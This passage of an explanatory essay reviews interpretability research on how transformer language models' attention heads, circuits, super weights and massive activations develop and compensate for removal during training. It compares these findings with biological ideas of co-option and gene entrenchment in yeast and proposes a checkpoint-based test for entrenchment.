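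They then removed the incentive to copy. If "red fox" had already occurred in a text, the "fox" in a second "red fox" no longer counted towards the loss. This excluded 32% of the training tokens. They trained one model with a billion parameters in this way and another in the ordinary way:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Without the reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with an induction score that ever exceeded 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
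| Accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens, at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy on 34 tasks that require more than copying | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, still copied with 93.5% accuracy, so the choice of excluded tokens, rather than their number, caused the loss of copying.

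Function-vector heads still developed in the model trained without the reward for copying, and they mattered for its accuracy. The ability to learn tasks from examples appeared at about the same point in training as in the ordinary model. This is good evidence that function-vector heads can develop without a large group of strong induction heads forming first.

It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, because one strong induction head and several weaker ones remained. It also doesn't show what happened in the ordinary model, where the new role of some heads may have developed from parts of the old one even though another route was available. The faster citrate experiments had the same limitation.

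Another experiment suggests why one head might take on both roles without the first helping the second. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output from step 5,000, which contained information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the untrained version of the same model. This raised the highest induction score of any head from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that then scored highest were also among the top five at the end of ordinary training, so their random starting weights may already have suited them to induction. If a head's starting weights or position also suited it to producing function vectors, it could take on both roles in turn for that reason alone.

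### Attention to grammar before grammatical ability

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, also changed training to test whether an early structure mattered. They studied BERT, a *masked language model*, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might attend from "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another from "nests" to "builds", the verb whose object it is. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation *syntactic attention structure*.

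The researchers measured this structure by using the model's attention to guess which words were grammatically connected, then comparing the guesses with a standard analysis. The structure appeared abruptly in all three training runs, during a steep drop in loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs that differed only slightly.

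The order suggests that the ability depends on the structure. To test this, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words. After 100,000 steps, they found:

| Attention between connected words | Loss | Accuracy on the grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
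| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising the structure throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities, but that the model eventually finds other ways to achieve some of them. The penalised model still scored 67% on a test where guessing would give 50%.

When Chen and colleagues briefly penalised the grammatical structure at the start of training, the loss improved slightly, though the benefit faded with longer training. This was probably because the structure competes with another way of improving. Under the penalty, the model began to improve in this other way at around step 6,000, perhaps by relying on which words occurred in the text more than on how they were connected. A short penalty gave the model some of the benefits of this alternative and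 still let the grammatical structure form. If the penalty lasted well beyond step 6,000, the structure never suddenly appeared, even after the penalty ended. The models did worst when the penalty ended while the alternative was emerging.

The heads seem to keep the same function, so none of this is co-option. It is evidence that one development depends on another, but a penalty that lasts throughout training also removes the structure from the finished model, so we can't tell whether grammar requires the structure only while the model is learning or afterwards as well. To test whether the structure is a scaffold, researchers could let it form and then penalise it once the model's grammar had improved.

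### Shared heads in a finished model

Reuse can also mean that one head serves several tasks at the same time. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and John gave a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". In the other, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the pencil's colour.

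They replaced each head's activity on one prompt with its activity on a different prompt to see which heads affected the answer. Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word, "John" or "pencil", and end with *mover heads* that copy a word into the answer. They differ mainly in the middle:

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | "John" occurs twice | "Pencil" occurs twice |
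| Direct the mover heads | *Inhibition heads* steer them away from "John" | *Content gatherer heads* steer them towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy the answer | "Mary" | "Blue" |

Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both. The model gave the right colour 49.6% of the time. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit behave more like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads also responded as expected from their roles in the name circuit, which is good evidence that the two tasks use the same mechanism.

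This evidence doesn't show which task came first. The heads may have developed for names and later served colours, or the reverse. They may also have learned from the start to copy one item out of several, in which case their function never changed. This last possibility is particularly plausible because language models train on many kinds of text at once, and any text that requires such copying can strengthen the same heads. Researchers who have saved checkpoints can examine earlier versions of the model directly, whereas biologists had to infer from a family tree whether the flagellum or the secretion system came first.

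### Old jobs and new heads

When researchers look at checkpoints, they sometimes find the opposite of co-option, in which a different part takes over the same job. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models learn that "the keys to the cabinet" should be followed by "are", not "is". Some neurons register that "keys" is plural, and attention heads carry this information to the position where the model predicts the verb.

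Ten versions of Pythia 410M learned this quickly, reaching a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training. Their accuracy changed little afterwards, ending at 91.7%, but the circuits kept changing. In Pythia 1B, two heads carried the information early in training and a third head did so later. But of the 21 neurons that together accounted for at least half of the effect at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding group at the end of training, though some of them supplied a different head.

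A researcher who saw only the finished model might assume that the third head had given the model the ability to match verbs to subjects, when the model could already do so without it. Yao and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that circuits in Pythia models tend to keep the same overall method while their components change. Biderman and colleagues infer from this that a claim about a particular neuron is often too specific to be a good scientific explanation.

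*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that heads in OLMo-7B also changed roles during training, often going from inactive to specialised and often back again. These changes meet the first requirements for co-option but not the last, because they don't show that an earlier role made a later one easier to learn.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, describe some of the missing training history for the task with Mary and John, though in Pythia instead of GPT-2 Medium. Early in training, the models preferred the wrong name. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, worse than guessing, even though its loss on ordinary text was still falling. The same thing happened in nine more training runs of that model.

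The cause was partly a set of heads that copied the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with an average from prompts without a repeated name, the model's preference shifted towards the right answer. The head that later did most to suppress the repeated name was almost inactive at this stage, and gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". They then transplanted the fully trained version of this head into the early model. In models of three sizes, the transplant produced 35% to 68% of the total improvement seen by the end of training, so the early model already contained much of what the head needed to work.

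The model's internal state at the second "John" also went from hurting its performance to helping it. Disrupting that state made the right answer more likely at step 2,000 but much less likely at the end of training. The later circuit may have used information that had previously made the model less accurate, which would be co-option of information instead of a head. But the intervention replaced everything stored at that position, so it can't show whether the same information took on a new role or different information replaced it.

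## Whether removing one part breaks a trained network

Removing one part of a trained network usually does little damage, but in some language models the loss of a single weight ruins the output. Muller expected most changes to an old, interlocked organism to do harm, because so many of its features had become necessary. If training interlocks a network's parts in the same way, removing one should usually cause serious damage.

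### Eight heads where one would do

When Singh and colleagues trained their small transformer without clamping anything, many of its eight second-layer heads became induction heads. They then removed these heads from the finished network one at a time. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other made no visible difference. They also switched off every second-layer head except one. With only Head 3, accuracy was about 98%, roughly the same as with the other seven together.

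They also trained networks with only one second-layer head active from the start. Whichever head it was, the network learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but weren't necessary for it. The first layer also had spare heads. Each of its three previous-token heads could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

The circuit still needs both kinds of head. If $p_1$ to $p_3$ are the strengths of the previous-token heads and $q_1$ to $q_8$ those of the induction heads, it behaves roughly like

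$$(p_1+p_2+p_3)\,(q_1+q_2+\cdots+q_8).$$

The effects of copies of the same part add together, and the totals for different kinds of part are then multiplied, as in the product model. If all the heads are equally strong, removing one induction head reduces the output by an eighth, but removing all three previous-token heads reduces it to zero. Someone who applied Behe's test by removing one head at a time would find no necessary parts in this circuit.

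Accuracy also understates the damage. Suppose each induction head raises the right label's score by 1 relative to the wrong label's. With eight heads, the network gives the wrong label a probability of about 1 in 3,000. With seven, the probability is about 1 in 1,100. The loss is then 2.7 times as high, but accuracy doesn't change because the right label still ranks first. The 1% drop from losing Head 3 is also larger than it sounds, because the intact network made only about one mistake in 10,000. Muller expected most changes to do some harm and very many to be fatal, and these results fit the first expectation much better than the second.

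In the fungal ring, spare abilities disappeared because mutations damaged one copy while the other still worked. Gradient descent doesn't damage parts at random, and as long as some loss remains, it can strengthen every head that helps reduce it, so copies are less likely to decay.

### Repair and cancellation

Language models can also compensate for a missing part without further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts. A later attention layer often then added more to the right answer's score. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

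It's unclear why a network would be able to cope with losing a layer, since nobody removes its layers in normal use. One earlier suggestion was *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the model McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. They speculate that gradient descent itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that can cope, but they did not test this.

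Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation when individual attention heads were removed, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

Part of self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before producing its output, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model scales up what is left. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing that head strengthens the scaling by 2%, the remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, and the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

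Some backups are much more specific. In GPT-2 small, three mover heads help write "Mary" in the task where John gives Mary a drink. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. Eight other heads make up most of the difference. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

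Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much more important each became after they removed the three mover heads. A known backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

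*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is always active, in proportion to how far a component's input has shifted, rather than switching on only in an emergency, as the word "backup" suggests. Deleting a part tests only one size of shift, so it can't distinguish a proportional response from a switch.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and it reversed more when that layer had written more. If one layer adds 10 to a score and the next subtracts 3, removing the first layer lowers the score by 7 instead of 10, because the second layer no longer subtracts 3. A researcher could easily mistake that difference of 3 for the network repairing the damage.

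In OLMo 7B, this correction was absent 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21%, and then strengthened. Later layers had therefore adapted to earlier ones, as we would expect from Muller's account. But the correction shrinks along with whatever it corrects, so this kind of adaptation doesn't necessarily make the earlier layer harder to remove.

### One weight among seven billion

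Some parts have no adequate backup. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero, and the model began to produce gibberish:

| What they removed | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One *super weight* | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

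A model that guessed evenly among 1,211 tokens would have a perplexity of 1,211. Before the change, the model's top prediction after "Summer is hot. Winter is" was "cold", with a probability of 81.4%. After the change, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Each model that Yu and colleagues examined had at most six super weights, mostly in early feed-forward layers. A super weight multiplies an already large input, which produces an enormous value in one entry of the residual stream. This value persists through the later layers regardless of the prompt. Researchers call such values *massive activations* and associate them with the attention sinks described earlier. Restoring the massive activation without restoring the super weight brought average accuracy back to only about 50%, so the weight must also matter in some other way.

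Super weights don't need precise values. When Yu and colleagues multiplied them by various factors up to 3, some increases slightly improved accuracy. Muller, by contrast, expected even slight alterations to be dangerous.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. They removed the two largest weights in five other models, found no effect, and concluded that not all language models have this weakness. But Yu and colleagues had located super weights by the spikes they cause, not by their size. Size is a poor guide to which weights are critical, so those five models may have super weights that the researchers missed.

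*Mixture-of-experts* models send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward networks, or "experts". *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these experts are similarly pivotal.

### Whether later parts came to depend on them

A super weight matters in the finished model, but Muller's claim is about how a part becomes necessary. Yu and colleagues did not test whether these models could have worked without their super weights earlier in training, and none of the follow-ups has shown that parts that developed later came to depend on them.

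*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that untrained models don't have massive activations and that these often peak early in training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) reports that in Pythia 410M, the three entries of the residual stream with the largest values at the end of training were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Which entries they were depended on chance, since three training runs with different random seeds had none of their top three in common.

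We would expect entrenchment to make an accidental choice permanent. But the choice could also last because nothing favours changing it, even if changing it would do no harm.

The spare entries did become weaker in that model during training. The top three entries accounted for 55% of the squared size of the residual stream at the sink token at step 16,000, and 99% by the end. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three reduced the average share of attention on the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three reduced it by 0.08. McClendon and colleagues did not repeat these removals later in training, so we don't know whether removing the top entries would have had a larger effect once the others had weakened.

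Language models don't inherently need massive activations. According to McClendon and colleagues, Park and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters without the usual extreme values by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Other researchers prevented massive activations by building an adjustable bias into attention, which seems to serve the same function. But when Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, divided the residual stream into a working space and a protected channel for the answer, massive activations formed again in the protected channel during training. These results suggest that massive activations do something useful that a model can also achieve by other means. An ordinary model's need for them therefore comes from how it was trained, but the model could have needed them from the moment they formed.

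In the handwritten-character task, the two-layer network relies on its first layer for the hybrid strategy, which is a clearer case of unnecessary dependence. Even in this case, the researchers did not show that the same network had earlier used the strategy without relying on that layer.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) makes the claim closest to Muller's. It follows *features*, patterns of activity that respond to recognisable properties of text, through the training of Pythia models. In Pythia 160M, 43% of the features that responded most broadly at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. The paper calls the survivors a "scaffold", but means that they stay in place and continue to support later features. Its main evidence for linking early features to later ones is that they respond in overlapping contexts, which shows that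 they are related but not that the later ones would fail without the earlier ones.

### Yeast with a gene missing

Biologists have similarly deleted yeast genes one at a time. Only about a fifth of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes are essential under ordinary laboratory conditions, so yeast also survives most single deletions.

Duplicate genes explain part of this tolerance. *Why are essential genes essential?* gives the example of *BDF1* and *BDF2*. Yeast can survive losing either gene but not both, much as the transformer could lose any one of its induction heads. *The Role of Protein Interactions in Mediating Essentiality and Synthetic Lethality* reports that 79% of essential genes have no duplicate, compared with 59% expected by chance. The other 21% are essential despite having one, perhaps partly because some duplicates can no longer work alone. *PARPAL* notes that a protein can depend on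 its own duplicate, especially when the two bind to each other, as Vma3 and Vma11 do in the fungal ring.

Yeast also has a form of self-repair. In *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels*, DeLuna, Springer and colleagues (2010) found that cells missing one gene of a duplicate pair made more of the other gene's protein, but only in conditions where they needed that protein to survive.

Over many generations, organisms seldom recover from losing a gene by relying on a duplicate of it. *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution* describes yeast populations that evolved in the laboratory after losing a gene. Of 128 genes whose loss the yeast at least partly overcame, only a quarter had a duplicate, and genes with duplicates were no easier to compensate for than others. The researchers found only one clear case in which yeast recovered by gaining extra copies of the duplicate, so most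 recoveries probably relied on changes elsewhere in the genome.

### How to test for entrenchment

Removing a part from a finished network shows how much the network uses it on a particular test, after any immediate compensation. It doesn't show when that dependence began. Repeating the removal at earlier checkpoints would help, but a growing effect is not enough to show entrenchment. Compare the earlier example of proteins A and B with the two-weight network, when training holds $a$ at 1 and $b$ grows from 0.1 to 1:

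| System and part removed | Early, intact | Early, part removed | Late, intact | Late, part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, without B | 80% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Two-weight network, without $a$ | 10% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In both systems, removing the part does more damage later than it does early on. But the proteins once did the job without B, while the network never produced anything without $a$. If Muller's claim is right, performance *without* the part should therefore get worse during training.

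A direct test would remove the same part at successive checkpoints and then retrain:

1. Clamp the part in its finished form from the start of training, for instance by making one head always attend to the previous token. Any change in how much the network needs it must then come from the other parts.
2. At each checkpoint, switch off the part and any copies of it, and measure how well the network does without them.
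3. Keep them off and continue training, with the same data and step size for every checkpoint. Record how long the network takes to catch up with an intact copy.
4. Repeat this with other parts whose removal initially does similar damage, and train another network without the part from the start.

If the part has become entrenched, removing it should hurt the network more at later checkpoints than at earlier ones, and recovery will probably take longer. If a network that never had the part eventually does just as well, the need for it came from the history of training, not from the task. The step size has to be the same for every recovery run because it usually shrinks during training, and a smaller step size would slow recovery from later checkpoints even without entrenchment.

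*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image classifier missing a quarter of the filters in one layer came within one percentage point of its original accuracy after one more pass through the training data. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), a small language model lost the neurons it relied on most to recognise names of people and places. It almost fully recovered after two passes of retraining and matched its original performance within eight, partly by moving the lost concepts to neurons in earlier layers. Both experiments removed parts only after the original training, so they show how replaceable a part is but not whether the network's dependence on it grew during that training.

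McClendon and colleagues came closer with a 51-million-parameter model. Starting from saved checkpoints, they zeroed the weights in every layer that produced the model's largest activation, then trained for another 200 to 300 steps, and the activation grew back. But they allowed the same part to return, so the model did not have to learn to work without it.

In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026), researchers removed one type of unit at epoch 0, 5, 10, 25 or 50 from small networks that imitate the electrical spikes of brain cells, then continued training. None of the 13 networks that lost the units at epoch 0 failed, compared with two of 13 at epoch 5, one of 12 at epoch 10, one of 12 at epoch 25 and none of 12 at epoch 50. One network reached 99.5% accuracy when trained without the units from the start, but only 53% when it lost them at epoch 5. This could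 mean that the network had come to depend on them, but four failures in 62 runs are too few to establish a pattern. If dependence grew steadily during training, removal at epoch 50 should also have caused the most failures, but it caused none.
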